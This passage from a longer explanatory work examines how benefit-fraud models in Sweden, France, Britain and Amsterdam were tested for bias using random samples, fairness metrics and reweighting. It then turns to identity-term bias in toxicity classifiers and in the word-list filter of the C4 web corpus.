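Rotterdam checked its model against only 101 randomly chosen people and withheld the results of most of its investigations. Benefit agencies in Sweden, France and Britain have also checked some cases at random, and the published results give more detail about their models' errors.

An agency can estimate how many errors a model misses by checking a random sample of the claims it didn't select. Suppose a model selects 500 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find errors in 200 of the 500. The model's precision is 40 per cent, but the agency can't tell whether the model caught most of the errors or only a few. The agency then checks 950 of the other 9,500 claims, chosen at random, and finds errors in 95. About 950 of the unselected claims probably contain an error, so the model caught 200 of roughly 1,150,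 or 17 per cent. The false positive rate is 300 wrongly selected claims out of about 8,850 correct ones, or 3.4 per cent. If the agency repeats the calculation for women and men separately, it can see whether women make more mistakes or the model only selects them more often.

### Swedish parents of sick children

In 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning to choose which benefit applicants to investigate. One of its models scored parents who claimed compensation for staying at home with a sick child. In 2018, ISF, the body that supervises the agency, concluded that this model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the finding and questioned ISF's method.

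The agency also refused nearly every request for information from journalists, including one for figures it had already published. ISF, however, released the data behind its report. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes what the newsroom and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found in that data. It covers 6,129 investigations from 2017 and records whether each one found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. About 978,000 people applied for the benefit that year, so the model selected roughly one in 190 applicants.

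The journalists used the random sample to estimate how many people in each group had made no mistakes. For example, men made up 44 per cent of the sample, which implies about 430,000 men among all applicants. The journalists multiplied this number by the share of sampled men without a mistake, then used the result to calculate the false positive rate for men. Each number in the table is the first group's result divided by the second group's.

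| Groups compared | Selection by the model | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | more than 1.5 | more than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | more than 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | more than 3 | 1.09 |

The case is clearest for women, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. Yet the model selected them more often and was right about them less often. The sample is too small, however, to rule out a modest difference in how often women and men make mistakes. If a fifth of applications contain a mistake, the gap can be estimated from 1,047 cases only to within about 5 percentage points.

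The fairness tests give conflicting results for people of foreign background, meaning those born abroad or with two parents born abroad. The agency could say that its selections were more reliable for this group than for people of Swedish background. But among people whose applications were in order, those of foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS in the same way.

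The journalists knew the results of the investigations but could not see the model or its inputs, the reverse of their situation in Rotterdam. They therefore could not find out why the model flagged some groups more often than others. They also could not combine traits to test, for instance, how it treated women of foreign background.

### A test that is easy to pass

The agency later wrote its own procedure for checking equal treatment, which first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the cases the model selected. The group fails if its share doubles or halves, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, so the model could have selected 78 women for every 22 men and still passed.

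Only a group that fails the first step goes on to the second, which compares its share of all selected cases with its share of the correctly selected ones. A difference of up to 10 percentage points is acceptable. For example, if a model selects 60 women and 40 men and is right about 24 of each, its precision is 40 per cent for women and 60 per cent for men. But women make up 60 per cent of the selected cases and 50 per cent of the correctly selected ones, so the model passes. If a group fails this step too, the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

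Lighthouse Reports applied both steps to the 2017 data. Only the group with higher education failed the first step, because its share had halved, and every group passed the second. The model therefore needed no changes by the agency's own standard.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That decision may protect an applicant from losing the benefit, but by then the applicant has already been investigated. Investigators also never see the files of people the model leaves out, so they cannot correct those omissions. When the journalists asked why the agency had an equal treatment procedure if selection did no harm, it replied that the procedure was "appropriate".

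A random sample does not correct a poor label either. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year through this benefit and that parents had deliberately taken 800 million of it. It based the estimate on another random sample, in which caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 per cent of applications. The caseworkers did not investigate intent. Instead, the agency counted two or more wrong days as fraud, which classified nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent. A threshold of four days would have cut that share to just over 6 per cent.

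Sweden's Data Protection Authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. The authority closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and had no plans to bring it back because employers now send it data on absences. Those data can show whether a parent was at work on a given day, which is better evidence than a resemblance to parents who made mistakes.

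### A French model trained on random checks

France used random checks to train a model as well as to test one. Its national family benefits fund, Cnaf, oversees 101 local offices (Caf), which pay benefits to 13.8 million households. From late 2019, the offices used a model built on data from October 2015 to March 2017 to help choose which files to check. A new model replaced it in January 2026.

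Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* explains how Cnaf built the replacement. Every year its staff check 6,000 randomly chosen files to estimate how common errors are. The model was trained on the checks from 2022 and 2023, about 12,000 files in all. Random selection avoids Rotterdam's problem of learning from people whom officials already suspected. To prevent a feedback loop, Cnaf also keeps the model fixed for several years instead of retraining it on the checks it prompts.

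Both models predict whether a file contains an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months. In the random checks, 18 per cent of files had one. These overpayments include honest mistakes as well as fraud, and only 7 per cent of the checks that the old model prompted in 2024 led to a finding of fraud. Underpayments make up a quarter of the money that checks correct, but neither model targets them. Cnaf says it excludes them because 10 per cent of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60 per cent of overpayments.

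Cnaf kept a sensitive input only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. It therefore dropped gender and address but kept some information about children's ages. It removed nationality even though special rules for foreign nationals can lead to overpayments. It also excluded data on earlier checks, phone calls and visits to its website. Similar data on contact with officials had dominated Rotterdam's earlier model.

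The model is a logistic regression, which gives each trait a fixed weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Each weight corresponds to an odds ratio, the factor by which a trait multiplies the odds of an overpayment. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the model, lists many of these ratios in its court brief, *Mémoire en observations*. They include 1.3 for a partner without work, 1.9 for benefits above €1,400 a month and 2.7 for an in-work benefit above €250 a month.

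If a household with none of these traits has a 10 per cent risk, or odds of 1 to 9, a household with all three has odds 1.3 × 1.9 × 2.7 = 6.7 times as high, or a 43 per cent risk. An income of twice the minimum wage has an odds ratio of 0.5, so it would lower the 10 per cent risk to about 5 per cent. Outsiders can do these calculations because Cnaf published the source code in January 2026, as its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) announced. Cnaf had refused to release the old model's code while that model was in use.

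A random sample represents only the period it comes from. In March 2025 France began filling in claimants' quarterly income declarations with data from employers, which should prevent many of the kinds of errors found in the training data. Cnaf therefore built a second version of the model for the months after the change. Each household's score covers the past 24 months and weights each version by the number of months it covers. By March 2027 scores will use only the second version. But Cnaf built both versions from checks made before the reform, so it still has to find out how well the second one works on new claims.

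### Single parents at the top of the list

In October 2025 Cnaf's statisticians compared the 5 per cent of households with the highest scores with all households. Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025) reports that the old and new models gave similar results for most groups. La Quadrature du Net reports that single parents, especially single mothers, were overrepresented in this top group. So were households with unemployed adults or a member from outside the European Union, although neither gender nor nationality was an input to the new model.

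The random checks help to explain the result for single parents. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) puts the share of single-parent files with a long, large overpayment at 31 per cent, compared with 18 per cent overall. Single parents account for 27 per cent of all such overpayments, which implies that they are about 16 per cent of households. They therefore make up:

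- about 16 per cent of the people a random selection would check
- 27 per cent of the households with the overpayments Cnaf is looking for
- 43 per cent of the highest 5 per cent of scores under the old model
- 49 per cent of the highest 1 per cent.

Some of this concentration would occur even if every score were right. When households are ranked by risk, a group with a higher average risk usually fills a larger share of the top places than its share of all overpayments. For example, if 10 of 100 single parents and 10 of 500 other households had a 60 per cent risk, and everyone else had a lower one, single parents would fill half of the top 20 places. Yet they would be only a sixth of the households and might account for much less than half of the overpayments.

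Cnaf's working group expected single parents' share of the households checked to fall from about 50 per cent to between 40 and 43 per cent if the offices checked the 5 per cent of households with the highest scores instead of the top 1 per cent. That would spread the burden more evenly, but it would also require 690,000 checks instead of 138,000. To find out whether the scores are too high for single parents, Cnaf would need to compare how often single parents and other households with the same score had received too much.

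Better sampling cannot settle whether it is fair to check people more often because they depend on complicated benefits. Cnaf told its ethics committee that the model responds to the rules of each benefit and does not target social groups. Members of the committee replied that some claimants face several kinds of complexity at once and need help with their declarations. If the rules cause the mistakes, simpler rules and pre-filled forms could reduce overpayments without singling anyone out.

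### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations challenged the old model before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more had joined by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). By then, the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, had sent the court an opinion supporting the claim of discrimination. The ombudsman's report, *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), describes the use of algorithms against benefit fraud in France as uneven but strongly encouraged.

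One dispute is over whether Cnaf's staff or its model decides whom to check. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision. Cnaf says that its staff choose whom to check and do not see the scores directly. The claimants answer that staff work from lists sorted by score. Cnaf's figures give some support to each side. Offices check nearly all the files in the top 1 per cent, but 37 per cent of files with a score of 0.9 or more went a year without a check. Cnaf also says that the model prompts fewer than 1 per cent of its checks, but 92 per cent of all checks are automatic comparisons of data. The model prompted 46 per cent of the checks that sworn inspectors made in person in 2024.

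The other dispute is about discrimination. Cnaf argues that it needs information about income and family to calculate benefits. La Quadrature du Net accepts that use but says that using the same facts to raise someone's risk score treats them less favourably. In court Cnaf also disputed the reliability of its own October study. The claimants point out that the study covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error could not have produced the gaps.

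The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026. Searches in early December 2026 turned up no ruling.

### Advances on Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests from new Universal Credit claimants for advances before their first regular payment. In the year to March 2025, the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The model refers high-risk requests to an official, who approves or refuses them.

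An internal assessment from February 2024 had already found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives newer figures. Age was the only legally protected trait on which DWP had enough data, but it also examined nationality, reported illness and whether people claimed as a couple. The table gives each group's rate divided by its comparison group's rate.

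| Group | Comparison group | Referred by the model | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
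| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 covers an unusual group that made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more important. The model referred them far more often than people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were right much less often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for older claimants and promised to retrain it, but saw only "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using it.

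DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, but this rule ignores their size. DWP therefore calls the result for couples consistent. The model referred couples nearly as often as single claimants, but the referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often. If 40 per cent of referrals of single claimants were correct, the figure for couples would be about 10 per cent.

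### Equal success and unequal treatment

Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, and the small difference could be due to chance. This does not establish that the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals only reflects more fraud, because the success rate covers only people the model referred. The model may not have referred others who were just as risky.

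In an invented example, 1,000 UK nationals and 1,000 non-UK nationals request an advance. In each group, 100 requests have a 50 per cent risk of fraud and 900 have a 5 per cent risk. A model refers all 100 of the riskier requests from non-UK nationals but only 44 of those from UK nationals. Half of the referrals in each group are correct, but the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, whose requests carry the same risks.

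A random check of the requests that the model did not refer would show that about 7.6 per cent of those from UK nationals were fraudulent, compared with 5 per cent of those from non-UK nationals. DWP already sends a random sample of low-risk requests to officials, but it doesn't use that sample in its two fairness measures.

As in the COMPAS dispute, honest people can also face unequal risks when success rates are equal. DWP's ratios imply that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be wrongly referred. The consequences are milder than in Rotterdam, since the typical delay for an approved request is one day, but that figure excludes honest people whose requests officials refuse.

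DWP counts a referral as correct when an official refuses the advance, but officials can be wrong. They may refuse an honest claimant who can't prove their circumstances, or approve a fraudster with convincing documents. Suppose the model refers 100 UK nationals, 40 of them fraudsters, and 100 non-UK nationals, 30 of them fraudsters. If officials refuse all the fraudsters and also nine honest non-UK nationals whose papers they distrust, the measured success rates are 40% and 39%, which hides the model's lower accuracy for non-UK nationals.

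DWP mixes high-risk requests with others and does not tell officials which ones the model flagged, so a high score can't influence their decisions. But officials can still see a claimant's circumstances, and any prejudice about those would affect both kinds of request.

### Three times better than chance

DWP says that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, which it describes as equal parts high-risk and low-risk requests. If DWP had simply pooled the two halves, the model could be at most twice as effective, not 2.9 times, because the high-risk half alone would give the pooled sample at least half of the model's success rate.

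DWP must therefore have given the halves different weights, most likely in proportion to their shares of all requests, but the assessment does not include the weights. Suppose the model marks 5 per cent of requests as high-risk, and officials find fraud in 29 per cent of those and 9 per cent of the others. Weighting the halves equally gives a fraud rate of 19 per cent, which makes the model look only 1.5 times as good as chance. Weighting them by their shares of all requests gives 0.05 × 29 + 0.95 × 9 = 10 per cent, and therefore the reported ratio of 2.9.

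The public cannot work out how much fraud the model catches from the figure of 2.9 alone, even if it is correct. In this example, the model finds 14.5 per cent of all fraud, which is 2.9 times the 5 per cent that a random check of 5 per cent of requests would find. To judge the model, outsiders would also need to know the share of requests it refers and the results of the random checks for each group.

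### The citizens' rights monitor

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans in Britain after Brexit, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and decided in August 2026 to take no further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP showed IMA staff classified information, which assured them that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

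If the information was complete, this rules out the most direct kind of discrimination. It doesn't explain why the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Other inputs can act as proxies for nationality, as the French study also suggests. The IMA went further and concluded that the Europeans it protects faced no greater risk of disadvantage from the model. They may fare better than other foreign nationals, but outsiders can't check this because DWP's published figures put all non-UK nationals in one group.

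## Amsterdam: an attempt to correct the training data by reweighting

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, while Rotterdam was still using one trained on people it had already investigated. Smart Check would choose which new benefit applications to investigate, a decision caseworkers had made until then. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

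The city wanted to investigate fewer people but reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than caseworkers. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city cared more about preventing such debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

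### Objections from welfare clients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. But in March 2022, the council told them to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor. It thought that processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the problem, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

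The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. Elected council members did not hear about it until March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

### Fifteen inputs and a threshold

The final model had 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that in its simplest form learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values:

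score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅))))

Here b is a constant, and f₁(x₁) is the amount that the first feature adds or subtracts. Suppose b is 0, an applicant's addresses add 0.4, their assets subtract 0.2, their earlier benefits add 0.1, and the other features add nothing. The total is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57, just above the threshold of 0.56 at which the city flagged an application. An official could tell this applicant that their addresses had raised the score above the threshold. Such an explanation was hardly possible with Rotterdam's 500 trees.

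A model whose calculations are clear can still be trained on poor labels. The developers trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

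### Four measures of the same model

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the first model and the numbers they imply per 1,000 people in each group.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
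| Worthy of investigation | 597 | 470 |
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Flagging rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The false positive share is the flagging rate multiplied by the share of flags that were wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, this is 53.04 per cent × 33.33 per cent, or 17.68 per cent. Dividing that by the share of these applicants whose applications needed no investigation (40.3 per cent) gives their false positive rate of 43.88 per cent.

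The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures. On the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong, the figure was higher for Dutch applicants. As with the reoffending scores, the groups' different base rates made it practically impossible to equalise all four measures.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the share of wrong flags as too focused on efficiency. This is a reasonable choice for a city worried about harm, but it makes the disadvantage to non-Dutch applicants look smaller, at 1.3 times the Dutch figure rather than 1.7 times under the false positive rate.

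Even if the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70 per cent, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants.

The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same check on its caseworkers. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often instead, but their bias was smaller overall.

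### How reweighting works

The developers tried to correct the model by changing how much each training example counted. The standard method comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Each example gets a weight that depends on its group and its label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common it would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1.

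In an invented example, a city has 1,000 past investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one. Caseworkers labelled 250 in each group as worthy of investigation, which is 42 per cent of the Western group and 62.5 per cent of the non-Western group. The Western cases with this label get a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2.

| | Cases | Weight | Cases × weight |
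|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 250 | 1.20 | 300 |
| Western, not worthy | 350 | 0.86 | 300 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 250 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 150 | 1.33 | 200 |

In the weighted data, cases labelled worthy of investigation make up half of each group. During training, an error on a case with a weight of 1.2 counts 1.2 times as much as an error on a case with a weight of 1. The method doesn't require changing any labels, and the finished model doesn't need to use an applicant's nationality.

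Amsterdam's model had no nationality input, so reweighting could affect its predictions only through other features. Suppose people with a non-Western nationality have more recorded addresses. Weighting weakens the part of the link between addresses and the label that comes from the difference between the groups. But if people with many addresses are also more often labelled worthy of investigation within each group, the model will still learn to flag them, and non-Western applicants will still be flagged more often.

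### What the weights assume

Kamiran and Calders had in mind records that reflect past discrimination, such as those of employers who favoured white men for senior jobs. If the groups really do differ, making them look alike has a drawback. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, using simulations with correct labels, repeated 3,000 times. In one scenario, a minority made up 20 per cent of the population and had a base rate of 13.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the majority. Reweighting roughly halved the gap in flagging rates, but the share of the minority's true cases that the model missed rose from 31 to 37 per cent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members.

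Most of the harm fell on the minority because the weights pull both groups towards the overall base rate, which is closer to the majority's. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the harm.

Ionescu and colleagues were thinking of medicine, where a missed case means a patient goes untreated. In Amsterdam, a missed case spares someone an investigation, but it can also leave them with a debt if the city discovers the mistake later. The city wanted to prevent such debts. Whether the weights corrected an injustice or hid a real difference depends on the labels, which were subjective in Amsterdam.

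Reweighting also pushes a model towards equal flagging rates, while Amsterdam judged its model by false positive share. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds for each group may equalise error rates better. That would be difficult in the Netherlands, where protected traits such as nationality are not allowed to be an explicit factor in a decision, apart from a few specific exceptions (Weerts, 2026, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights).

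### From a successful test to a failed pilot

On the test data, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city had wanted. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

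Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially after the reweighting. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked the results for parents. Developers can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, as in the COMPAS example, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

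The pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations rose, while applications flagged by Smart Check were about as likely to deserve one as those flagged by caseworkers.

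The openresearch.amsterdam account is more favourable, stating that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is more credible because it rests on the city's own counts from the pilot. The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, since a gap can appear in the results but be too small to rule out chance.

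### Why the bias changed direction

The city had corrected only for nationality, but in the pilot the gender gap reversed as well. On the earlier test data, the reweighted model had still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The weights did not change between that test and the pilot, so they cannot explain the reversal by themselves. The new cases must have differed in some way, or chance played a part.

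With so few applications, the gap could well be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would do so less than 4 per cent of the time. Women are wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more often in both cases, so the reported 22 per cent gap is not enough on its own to show whether the model was biased against women.

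The applicants had also changed. The developers had set the weights using past investigations, in which non-Western cases were more often labelled worthy of investigation. If that difference was smaller among everyone who applied in mid-2023, the correction would have been too strong and would have shifted wrongful flags towards Dutch applicants.

The threshold best explains the extra investigations. As in Rotterdam, the high share of positive cases in the training data inflated the scores. If 7 per cent of applications deserve an investigation and nothing else differs, an application with a score of 0.56 has only about a 9 per cent chance of deserving one. Lighthouse Reports writes that the city could easily have solved this problem by raising the threshold. It is less clear that a higher threshold would have removed the bias.

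Subjective judgments may have affected the pilot's results as well as the training data. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group deserve an investigation. If reviewers confirm 40 of the Dutch flags but are quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants and confirm 50 of theirs, the model will seem to have wrongly flagged 60 Dutch people and 50 non-Dutch people. But city experts also judged the flags in the earlier test, where the model seemed to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often. Their judgment can explain the reversal only if the reviewers or their standards changed between that test and the pilot.

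The city's record-keeping makes it harder to decide between these explanations. When officials reran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse Reports, they could not reconstruct which cases they had used for training and which for testing, so nobody can check that a test leaves out cases the model was trained on. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were the same.

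Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for one trait at a time. These totals cannot show how the model treated people with a combination of traits, such as women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against such groups in place.

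### A failure or a working safeguard

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective". De Zwart, who had recommended ending the project shortly before Groot Wassink did, considers the project "fundamentally a bad idea" that no technical correction could have saved. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

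Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised, since her group had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all. Weerts's findings support her concern. Weerts concludes that fairness measures and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination, because doing so also depends on how an organisation uses the model and whether people can challenge a decision.

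The live test worked as a safeguard because it revealed faults within months and the city acted on them. The earlier checks were less effective. They missed a badly set threshold, which the developers could have anticipated by comparing the training data with the caseworkers' usual flagging rate. As a result, the fault affected applicants before it was discovered. The city could have avoided this by scoring their applications without acting on the results, as it had done in the first test.

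Stopping Smart Check also meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, says going back to them was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and adds that her group had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

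## Sexual orientation and gender identity: filtered text, annotators' labels and dating photographs

Amsterdam could check its model for bias by nationality and gender because it had records of both. Few organisations record sexual orientation or gender identity, so most research on these traits uses text that mentions them or photographs of people who have made their orientation or identity public.

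### Comments that contain the word "gay"

Websites use toxicity models to find abusive comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes one that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

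The table compares how often some words appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column is an estimate that assumes 9.6 per cent of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Toxic share of comments with the word (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
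| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

Estimates for the rarer words are rough, since about 25 comments contained "transgender". But the training data included several hundred comments with "gay", most of them abusive. The raters may have labelled all of these correctly. The model went wrong because people arguing on talk pages had used the word mainly as an insult, so there were too few harmless examples to learn from.

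To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity words into the same set of sentences. Some sentences were harmless, such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything", and others were abusive, such as "I hate all [word]". This produced 77,000 test examples, half of them toxic. They then calculated the false positive rate for each word t and added up the differences from the overall rate:

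false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A model that treated every word alike would score zero.

As a remedy, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words neutrally. They balanced the examples separately for each range of lengths because toxic comments tend to be short. They did not have to label the new passages by hand, but they checked 1,000 and found 99.5 per cent harmless. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages added.

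The measure fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the targeted passages, but rose to 77.7 with the random ones. More than two thirds of the disparity therefore remained even with the targeted passages. These sums seem to cover ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap between a word's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 to 11 percentage points. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

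Researchers later found that deleting the identity words from the Wikipedia comments, a seemingly simpler solution, did not lower the false positive rate for groups such as gay people. But hiding some of the words during training cut the rate by more than 60 per cent for "gay" and "homosexual".

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a tutorial on training models with pairs of sentences that differ only in an identity term. In its example, a model scored "I am a lesbian" at 0.51 for toxicity and "I am a man" at 0.2. This pair changes gender as well as orientation, so "I am a straight woman" would have been a better comparison.

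The harm depends on what a website does with the scores. If it deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, its users will find it hard to discuss being gay. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments with the word "gay" could appear sooner than others.

Maarten Sap and colleagues reported a related problem with African American English in 2019. In datasets of abusive speech, features of the dialect were associated with the label "toxic", and models trained on such data can flag a friendly greeting. Adding neutral articles may not help much. If raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, the labels are wrong, as they were at the medical school whose program copied its selectors' decisions.

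### How a list of banned words removed harmless pages

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which developers filter before training. Developers trained early large language models such as T5 on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a filtered version of an April 2019 copy of much of the public web. One of C4's filters deletes any page that contains even one word from a list of "bad" words, including "sex" and "porn". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where losing a harmless phrase matters much less than losing a whole page.

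In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the collection with and without this filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 per cent, but 21 per cent of the text. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as those that remained, as would be expected, since a longer page has more chances to contain a banned word.

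Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

They then tested which identity words were most closely linked to removal, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

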